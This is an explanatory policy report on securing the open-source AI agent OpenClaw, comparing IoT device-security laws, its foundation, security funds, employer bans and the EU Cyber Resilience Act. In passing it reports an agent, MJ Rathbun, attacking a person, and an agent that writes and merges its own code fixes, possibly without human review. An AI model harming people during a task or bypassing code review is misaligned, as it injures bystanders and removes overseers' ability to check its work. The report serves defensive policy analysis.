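OPSS can also halt sales, order a recall or ask a court to have products destroyed. But a manufacturer's main duty on security updates is to state how long it will provide them. A buyer who sees a short period can choose another product. This helps buyers who care about their own security, but those who ignore the harm to strangers may still choose the cheaper camera.

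### Is there evidence that the rules worked?

The best recent evidence covers what the regulator did, but shows little about how devices changed. In the year to March 2026, OPSS assessed more than 100 connected products and checked over 200 manufacturers' policies for receiving vulnerability reports, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It bought products such as smart locks and thermostats to test, and sought corrections where it found faults. OPSS writes that its work established a clearer baseline of compliance, but doesn't publish the baseline figure.

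It does publish such figures for other industries. The same report gives a compliance rate of 87% for one group of battery producers and notes that all 28 makers of a type of safety glass initially failed a documentation requirement. A similar figure for connected devices, published each year, would show whether compliance was improving.

OPSS doesn't seem to have used its strongest powers much. Its list of formal enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 has five entries, none under the device-security law. They concern an Ethernet cable's fire rating, doors, toys and foaming soap. Manufacturers may have corrected their products after informal advice, perhaps encouraged by the threat of a large fine. But the list would look the same if OPSS had missed many insecure devices.

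Even full compliance in one place would solve only part of the problem. If California's law had been in force in 2016, it would have directly covered few of the devices Mirai infected, because few were in the United States. It could still have helped if manufacturers had found it cheaper to use one safe design worldwide. Researchers could test for that effect by buying the same models in California and in countries without such a law, then comparing their default logins. They would have to allow for older devices, which can stay in use for years after a law changes what shops may sell.

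### How far the comparison with agents holds

OpenClaw's early users had some of the same problems, including exposed control pages, missing passwords and outdated versions.

OpenClaw never had a single password that worked on every installation, and by default it accepted connections only from the same computer, so Mirai's list of 62 logins would have been little use against it. But the installations share their code, so a single flaw can affect all of them, as happened with the routers in November 2016. The OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-25253 was harder to exploit on a large scale than the router flaw because each owner first had to open a malicious link or page.

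A flaw that needed no action from the owner could spread much faster. In its first 20 hours, Mirai infected about as many devices as there were exposed OpenClaw installations in Censys's March count. The fix for CVE-2026-25253 took about two days, which would have been far too slow against something like Mirai. For exposed services, keeping strangers out therefore matters more than patching quickly.

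The harm also falls on different people. A hijacked agent can expose its owner's email, passwords and money, so an owner who understands the danger has a strong reason to prevent it. Externality therefore explains insecure cameras better than insecure agents. Many agent owners act against their own interests because they don't know the risk or find the protections inconvenient. Warnings have a better chance of working here than they had with cameras, provided they reach people in time.

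Insecure agents can still harm people other than their owners. An owner's mailbox contains other people's private messages, and an attacker could use the agent to send those people convincing requests for money. The operator of MJ Rathbun suffered little when the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. A rented server running an agent usually has a much faster connection than a camera, so an attacker would need fewer servers than cameras for a denial-of-service attack. An owner who considers only their own losses will spend too little on preventing these harms.

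### What the device laws would miss

Neither law covers the usual OpenClaw installation. California's law applies to physical devices and doesn't hold manufacturers responsible for unrelated software that users add. It also doesn't require online software stores to review or enforce compliance, so ClawHub wouldn't have to check skills. The British rules exclude desktop computers, and laptops and tablets that can't connect to a mobile network, unless the manufacturer designed them exclusively for children under 14.

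A company that sold a small home hub with OpenClaw already installed would probably be in a different position, because it would be selling a connected device. The same code could therefore carry legal duties when somebody sells it in a box and none under these laws when the owner downloads it. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act reaches further into software.)

A camera manufacturer can stop shipments and pay for a recall out of its sales. OpenClaw's maintainers don't sell the program, and they can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or forked. Mirai's creators couldn't have withdrawn their code after 30 September either. A large fine might persuade volunteers to stop publishing, but it wouldn't remove the software from anyone's computer, and the remaining users would have nobody to fix it.

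Some of the device rules don't depend on a sale, because maintainers can build them into the program:

| Device rule | Could a default do the same for agents? | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| No shared or weak passwords | Yes, if setup creates a long random token and refuses weak replacements | Protection after someone steals the token |
| No remote access until the owner allows it | Yes | Protection for owners who open access carelessly |
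| Limits on password guessing | Yes | Protection against flaws that bypass the login |
| Automatic security updates | Partly | People to write and check the fixes |
| A contact for reporting flaws | No, though volunteers can provide one | Someone with a duty to answer |
| A stated support period | No, though volunteers can promise one | Someone with a duty to keep the promise |
| Recalls, sales bans and fines | No | A seller |

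The first three defaults deal with the methods Mirai originally used. OpenClaw's maintainers could also adopt them more easily than the camera industry could, because one OpenClaw release can change the setup for everyone who installs the official version. Mirai's targets came from dozens of manufacturers, each of which had to change its own products.

Automatic updates are harder to rely on when the software has no seller. Turning them on by default can get a fix installed overnight, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will still be writing fixes next year. A manufacturer that breaks the British rules can face a fine, but if OpenClaw's maintainers break their promise to support extended-stable releases, users can only complain or switch to another program.

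## Who can slow or secure such a project now?

The OpenClaw Foundation, which has paid staff and large donors, took over the care of the project in July 2026, giving users an organisation to complain to. Others also have some power over the software. Companies can pay for repairs, employers can keep the agent off their computers, and the European Union has passed a law that covers some open-source organisations. Almost all of these groups acted after January, when OpenClaw was already spreading quickly.

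### How independent is the foundation?

The foundation is an American non-profit that looks after the official version of OpenClaw. Whoever manages that version can slow the project more directly than anyone else. They could hold back a release until a second person had read every change to the sender checks, or stop accepting new chat adapters for a month.

OpenClaw's launch announcement lists six full-time engineers and four other full-time staff who handle partnerships, finance, community and hiring. If the engineers spent eight hours a day reviewing code, at 15 minutes per pull request, they could review 192 a day. Contributors were sending about 544 a day in March. Red Hat and Tencent also pay people to work on the project, so its real capacity is larger, but the foundation's own staff couldn't have kept up with the pull requests arriving in the spring.

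It is hard to tell what the foundation has changed. Monthly commits fell by more than half between May and June, before it launched. Version 2.0's check for unsafe network settings and the outside audit came afterwards, but maintainers such as Vincent Koc had been working on security for months and might have made the same changes anyway. The foundation doesn't promise to slow down, and its announcement ends with a pledge to keep "doing what we've always done: shipping."

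When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, he wrote on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would "stay open and independent". The promise of openness is easier to believe than the promise of independence, because OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code, and nobody can take back versions that people already have. Red Hat, a founding member, says it joined partly because people worry that a single corporate backer might change the licence or start charging for features. Having several backers makes that less likely. If it happened anyway, people could fork the last free version, but they would then have to find and fix its flaws themselves.

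Independence in decision-making is more doubtful. According to the foundation, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Peter Steinberger works for OpenAI, where he leads Claw Labs, a team that develops shared product improvements. OpenAI is also a major donor, helps pay for the project's use of AI models and supplies a security tool. His author page on OpenClaw's site, *Peter Steinberger*, lists him under the foundation, so readers of his security posts there may not realise that he works for OpenAI.

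If a safer default would delay a feature that OpenAI wanted for its own agents, the person deciding would have a duty to OpenClaw's users and an employer who didn't want the delay. There is no sign that OpenAI has influenced a decision in this way. OpenClaw still works with competing models, and the foundation's largest donor is the University of Michigan. But the foundation's announcement doesn't give the size of any donation or name a board that could overrule Steinberger. Publishing both would make the foundation's claim much easier to check. A recorded decision against OpenAI's wishes would be even better evidence.

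OpenAI's money and tools probably help to find flaws in OpenClaw, and a project that refused them would need to replace them, so more independence wouldn't necessarily make OpenClaw safer. The risk is that one company now employs the project's leader, funds its foundation and sponsors the programme that audited its code.

### What $10,000 and three weeks of training can do

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives maintainers money and security training. The fund spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects in its fourth session, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Each project receives $6,000 during a three-week course, then $2,000 at check-ins after six and twelve months. The course covers the basics of open-source security, threat modelling, secure coding, AI security and how to handle vulnerabilities.

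GitHub invited OpenClaw to the course because it was the fastest-growing project on the site. By the end, the maintainers had written an incident response plan, audited the automated workflows that build and test the code, and started using more of GitHub's security tools. An incident response plan would have been useful in January, when Steinberger lost several account names within minutes.

The money itself doesn't buy much work. At $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours. At the spring's pace, handling OpenClaw's vulnerability reports would probably have used up those hours in a little over four days.

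The training may matter more because the maintainers can keep using it. Josh Lehman told GitHub that agents can do almost anything he asks, but that he now knows what to ask for. Josh Avant remembered a presenter whose first instruction for an emergency was to get a cup of coffee and take a breath. Koc valued meeting other maintainers who faced the same problems. These comments suggest that the maintainers found the training useful, but don't show that they fixed flaws any faster afterwards.

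Taking part also takes time. The developers of evcc, a program that manages electric-car charging, attended an earlier round with 98 maintainers from 67 projects. evcc's *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026) describes about 20 live video sessions in one month, with tasks in between. If each session took an hour and the tasks took as long again, one maintainer would have spent about 40 hours. That is reasonable for a year of better habits, but a lone volunteer might have to stop reading vulnerability reports to make time for the course.

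GitHub judges the results of its own programme. Its *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes "significant security improvements" at all 71 projects in the first two sessions. A better test would compare how long accepted projects and similar applicants that didn't get a place took to fix reported flaws before and after the course.

### Patch the Planet brings patches as well as reports

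OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits on 22 June 2026. OpenClaw wasn't among the first participants OpenAI named, and the results of its audit came out in September. An engineer first asks the maintainers where they most need help. The engineer then uses OpenAI's models to search for flaws, reproduces each one, removes duplicates and corrects the severity ratings. According to OpenAI, the engineers also write patches and tests, but the maintainers decide what to accept.

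The programme therefore addresses a shortage that most scanners make worse. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* argues that finding bugs is now easier than the work that follows. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers opened 64 public pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of receiving a private report.

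The longer record is less tidy. In its running tally, Trail of Bits counts 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases:

| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had merged about 70% of the patches available through Patch the Planet, so most of the delay came before anyone had written a patch. Even with professional engineers and OpenAI's best models, the programme was finding problems faster than people were fixing them. The share of problems it found that had a merged fix is still about twice the 12% for the flaws Anthropic has reported through Project Glasswing. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the projects in Patch the Planet asked for help and its tally may include ordinary bugs.

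Volunteers still have to read what the engineers send. One maintainer praised the findings as accurate but said it would "take us a while to get through them all". Trail of Bits chose the comments on its page, so they probably don't include any from the least satisfied participants.

At June's pace, OpenClaw's developers would have made about 1,660 commits during the usual one-week review, so parts of the review could have been out of date before it ended. Tools that stay useful after a review may help more. Trail of Bits found that a clear written threat model greatly reduced false reports at one cryptography project, and maintainers can write a threat model without waiting for a place in the programme.

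Both programmes reached OpenClaw after it had become famous. Sponsors have good reasons to choose widely used projects, since a fix there protects more people. Nobody at either programme could have known in December how quickly OpenClaw would grow, but GitHub was better placed than anyone to notice in January, because the growth was happening on its own site.

Companies that sell access to AI models could also refuse requests from OpenClaw versions with a known critical flaw, if OpenClaw sent its version number with each request. Because an agent can't work without a model, this would put much more pressure on owners to update than a warning does. But it would also cut people off in the middle of their work, and owners could avoid it by running a model on their own machines.

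### Employers said no, and OpenClaw built a product for them

An employer can ban OpenClaw from work computers in a day without anyone else's agreement. It can also deny the agent access to company email or code. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a product announcement on the OpenClaw site, that IT departments in most organisations ban such agents altogether by default. Lin cites feedback from organisations but no survey, so "most" is an impression. It is believable because Lin had little reason to exaggerate how many have refused in an announcement meant to attract companies.

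Harvard's D3 institute also advises most business leaders that OpenClaw's risks outweigh its benefits. It says the 135,000 exposed installations that SecurityScorecard reported are leaking keys and credentials, but an installation with an exposed page isn't necessarily open to strangers. A company can still have good reasons to ban OpenClaw, because its trust model doesn't cover most shared use at work.

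It is unclear how effective bans are. They require no work from volunteers, and they protect company data on computers the employer manages, but not data that employees give to an agent on a personal account. Lin writes that use of agents like OpenClaw remains limited almost a year after OpenClaw's release. Bans may be part of the reason, but cost, unreliability and lack of interest could also explain it.

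Refusals have influenced what the project builds, though. According to Futurum Group's *OpenClaw Introduces Maturity Scorecard for AI Feature Selection*, the longer-lived releases and a public scorecard of each feature's maturity are responses to corporate buyers' concerns. OpenClaw Enterprise, announced on 29 September 2026, goes further by letting several groups use agents on one system while keeping the groups apart, separating trusted from untrusted work, and giving administrators detailed permissions and a record of what the agents do.

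The product is free and open source, but unfinished. Lin recommends it only for internal pilots until version 1.0, planned for later in 2026. Red Hat and OpenAI helped build it and are testing it. OpenAI started the work and then donated it to the foundation, another sign of how closely OpenAI and the foundation are connected.

In the announcement, an OpenAI employee praises an agent called Androidclaw that finds the cause of a fault, writes a fix, opens a pull request and merges it. Lin doesn't say whether a person approves the change first. If nobody does, the agent skips the code review that companies were supposed to do better than volunteers. The announcement also gives no results from staged attacks, which companies will need before they can judge whether the new boundaries hold.

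People who use OpenClaw at home gain little from a system designed for administrators, because beginners won't set it up. The foundation also has a second product to maintain, although Red Hat and NVIDIA share the work. Home users would benefit if the maintainers moved the best protections, such as a sandbox that is on by default, into the ordinary version.

### Warnings from governments

Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger* reports that China's industry ministry had issued a security notice about OpenClaw by around the time OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. The notice didn't stop people from trying the agent, since Chinese traffic surged in March. It may have led some of them to install it more carefully, or kept it out of some offices, but traffic figures don't measure either effect.

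A warning, such as the university notice on CVE-2026-25253, is quick to issue and requires no work from volunteers, but it helps only people who see it and act on it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has instead advised developers on limiting an agent's powers. If developers follow that advice, it could protect users who never read government websites.

Governments can also ban the software on their own computers, much as an employer can. Stopping private use would be far harder, because even if a state blocked the official download, people could still install a fork, which might be less safe than the original.

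### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets binding security rules for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the product counts as commercial activity. Requiring users to hand over personal data for unrelated purposes can also count, as can giving software away to make money from another service. Accepting donations without aiming for a profit doesn't count.

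The law created a new category, the *open-source software steward*. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. An individual can't be a steward, nor can an organisation that helps only occasionally.

The OpenClaw Foundation fits this description closely. It exists to look after the project, and Microsoft and NVIDIA build OpenClaw into their own products. The law treats regular contributions or funding from such companies as a sign that the software is meant for commercial use. The table applies the rules to people and organisations around OpenClaw, though only the authorities or a court could settle a disputed case.

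| Who | Probable status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| One person who gives an agent away, as Steinberger did in January | Outside the law | None |
| A volunteer who sends a patch to someone else's project | Outside the law | None |
| The OpenClaw Foundation | Steward | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting |
| A company that sells a home hub with OpenClaw installed | Manufacturer | Secure design, risk assessment, repairs, reporting, usually at least five years of support |
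| ClawHub, if it only hosts free skills | Outside the law for hosting alone | None |

Under the Act, manufacturers can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but stewards are exempt from administrative fines. A steward's security policy must encourage safe development and explain how the project handles vulnerabilities. OpenClaw already has a trust model, an address for reports and an incident plan, so the foundation may need to do little more than combine them and keep them current.

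The rules for manufacturers could help OpenClaw more. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must fix it in its own product, tell the component's maintainers and, where appropriate, share the fix. That addresses Steinberger's complaint about companies that keep a private fork and don't contribute. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software which runs only on a company's servers usually falls outside the law. Whether the law applies to Microsoft's Scout would therefore depend partly on whether customers install any software.

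### What began in September 2026

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026 and covers older products as well as new ones. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers must also inform affected users. Few OpenClaw owners could have counted on being informed in January.

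The time limit for reporting starts when a manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that an attack is happening. Manufacturers don't have to report a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. On 4 February, the University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation of CVE-2026-25253, so even a company that sold OpenClaw might have had nothing to report about its best-known flaw. The malicious skills on ClawHub probably wouldn't have required a report either, because they didn't rely on a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

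Official sources differ on whether stewards must report yet. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists stewards alongside manufacturers. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must now report. But the European Commission's reporting page, *Cyber Resilience Act*, mentions only manufacturers. The law supports the narrower reading. Article 14, which sets out the manufacturers' duty, took effect in September. Article 24, which extends that duty to stewards, doesn't apply until December 2027. A careful foundation could still report now, since under the Act a notification doesn't by itself increase anyone's liability.

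The first duty seems manageable for those it covers. In *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026), the podcast's host sums up his guest's view as "not too bad", with many more requirements to come. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed that the reporting website was working by 14 September. Lack of knowledge about the law is a bigger problem. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the deadline and unready for it. Many of them may have no duties under the law, but they would have to understand it to know that.

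The EU has made few changes to the Cyber Resilience Act since 2024. It published a correction that December, *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). Digital Policy Alert records a provision, in force since 2 August 2026, that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements with the Cyber Resilience Act. In June, governments in the Council of the European Union were still negotiating a separate proposal for national entry points, part of a wider plan to simplify reporting. Orrick's September 2026 account still describes separate duties for stewards and an exemption for individuals who give software away. It draws on non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July.

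Nobody can yet measure whether the Act makes software safer. The Commission must assess the reporting website by September 2028 and the whole Act by December 2030, whereas OpenClaw went from its first commit to hundreds of thousands of stars in about three months.

### Comparing the options

| Who acts | Gap addressed | Speed | Evidence of effect | Burden on volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw Foundation | Too few paid maintainers | Launched about six months after the January rush | Hard to separate from work already under way | Falls if staff take over routine work |
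| GitHub's fund | Training and planning | Three-week course, after OpenClaw became famous | Completed tasks, reported by GitHub | Probably dozens of hours |
| Patch the Planet | Checking and fixing flaws | One week per project; OpenClaw's results came in September | 23% of issues had merged patches across all projects | Moderate, since maintainers must review patches |
| Employer bans | Agents with access to work data | A day or so | Little measured, but OpenClaw changed its products | None |
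| OpenClaw Enterprise | Shared use and permissions | Ten months after the first release, still in pilots | No published attack tests | A second product to maintain |
| Government warnings | Lack of awareness | Weeks | Chinese traffic rose sharply after a notice | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sellers and foundations without security duties | Reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | None yet | None for unpaid individuals, some paperwork for foundations |

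No measure in the table would have both reached Steinberger in time and reduced his work. Bans and warnings are fast because they require no work from the maintainers, but for the same reason they don't fix any code. The measures that add people took at least several months to arrive, though a fund could act much sooner if it watched for projects that were growing suddenly.

### Would legal duties deter hobbyists?

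Open-source groups feared that the Cyber Resilience Act would make volunteers responsible for software they gave away. In *Update on EU Software Regulation*, written for the Apache Software Foundation, van Gulik recalls that the foundation and many others raised concerns over two years. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility if the software breaks, and van Gulik thought the new rules would override most of those disclaimers. When negotiators agreed on the terms in late 2023, ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* called the result a reprieve, and Apache also welcomed the changes.

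The fear was reasonable. Steinberger called OpenClaw his "playground project". If he had needed a risk assessment and a promise of five years' support before publishing it, he might well have kept it to himself. Many people whose projects never get more than a few users would do the same, even though their mistakes harm almost nobody. The public would lose a lot of useful software and gain very little safety.

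The Act answers the objection by starting its heavier duties with commercial use. A company that profits from OpenClaw can afford to check it, and a foundation has lighter duties and faces no fines. The law also lets the Commission set up voluntary security assessments that companies could pay for, so volunteers wouldn't have to bear the cost. Some details are still unsettled. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), a post for the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organisation, reports that people had many questions about what stewards must do, though most of these don't affect someone with a weekend project.

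This answer would not have covered OpenClaw during most of its early growth. Until he had a foundation or a paid version, Steinberger would have had no duties however many people installed the program, even though attackers can target free agents as well as paid ones.

Duties could instead begin when a project reaches a certain size, such as 100,000 active installations. OpenClaw's daily update check would give a better count than stars, but a maintainer who wanted to stay below the threshold could remove the check. A volunteer would also need time to prepare. If OpenClaw had crossed the threshold on 30 January and had 90 days to comply, its duties would have started on 30 April, after the ClawHavoc campaign and the many vulnerability reports that spring.

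Imposing security duties on projects above a certain size would work better if the projects got help first. GitHub could contact any project that gained 50,000 stars in a month and offer an engineer for a week, money for a second maintainer and a short list of urgent checks. Few projects grow that fast, so the cost would be small. The duties could come later and be limited to an address for security reports, safe default network settings and a way to warn users inside the program.

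Some maintainers would still refuse, and they should be able to. A volunteer who never wanted to run a large project could mark it as unmaintained and let others fork it. The sponsor could then help users choose a successor. Without that help, a tired maintainer might give the project to the first stranger who offered, as event-stream's maintainer did in 2018.
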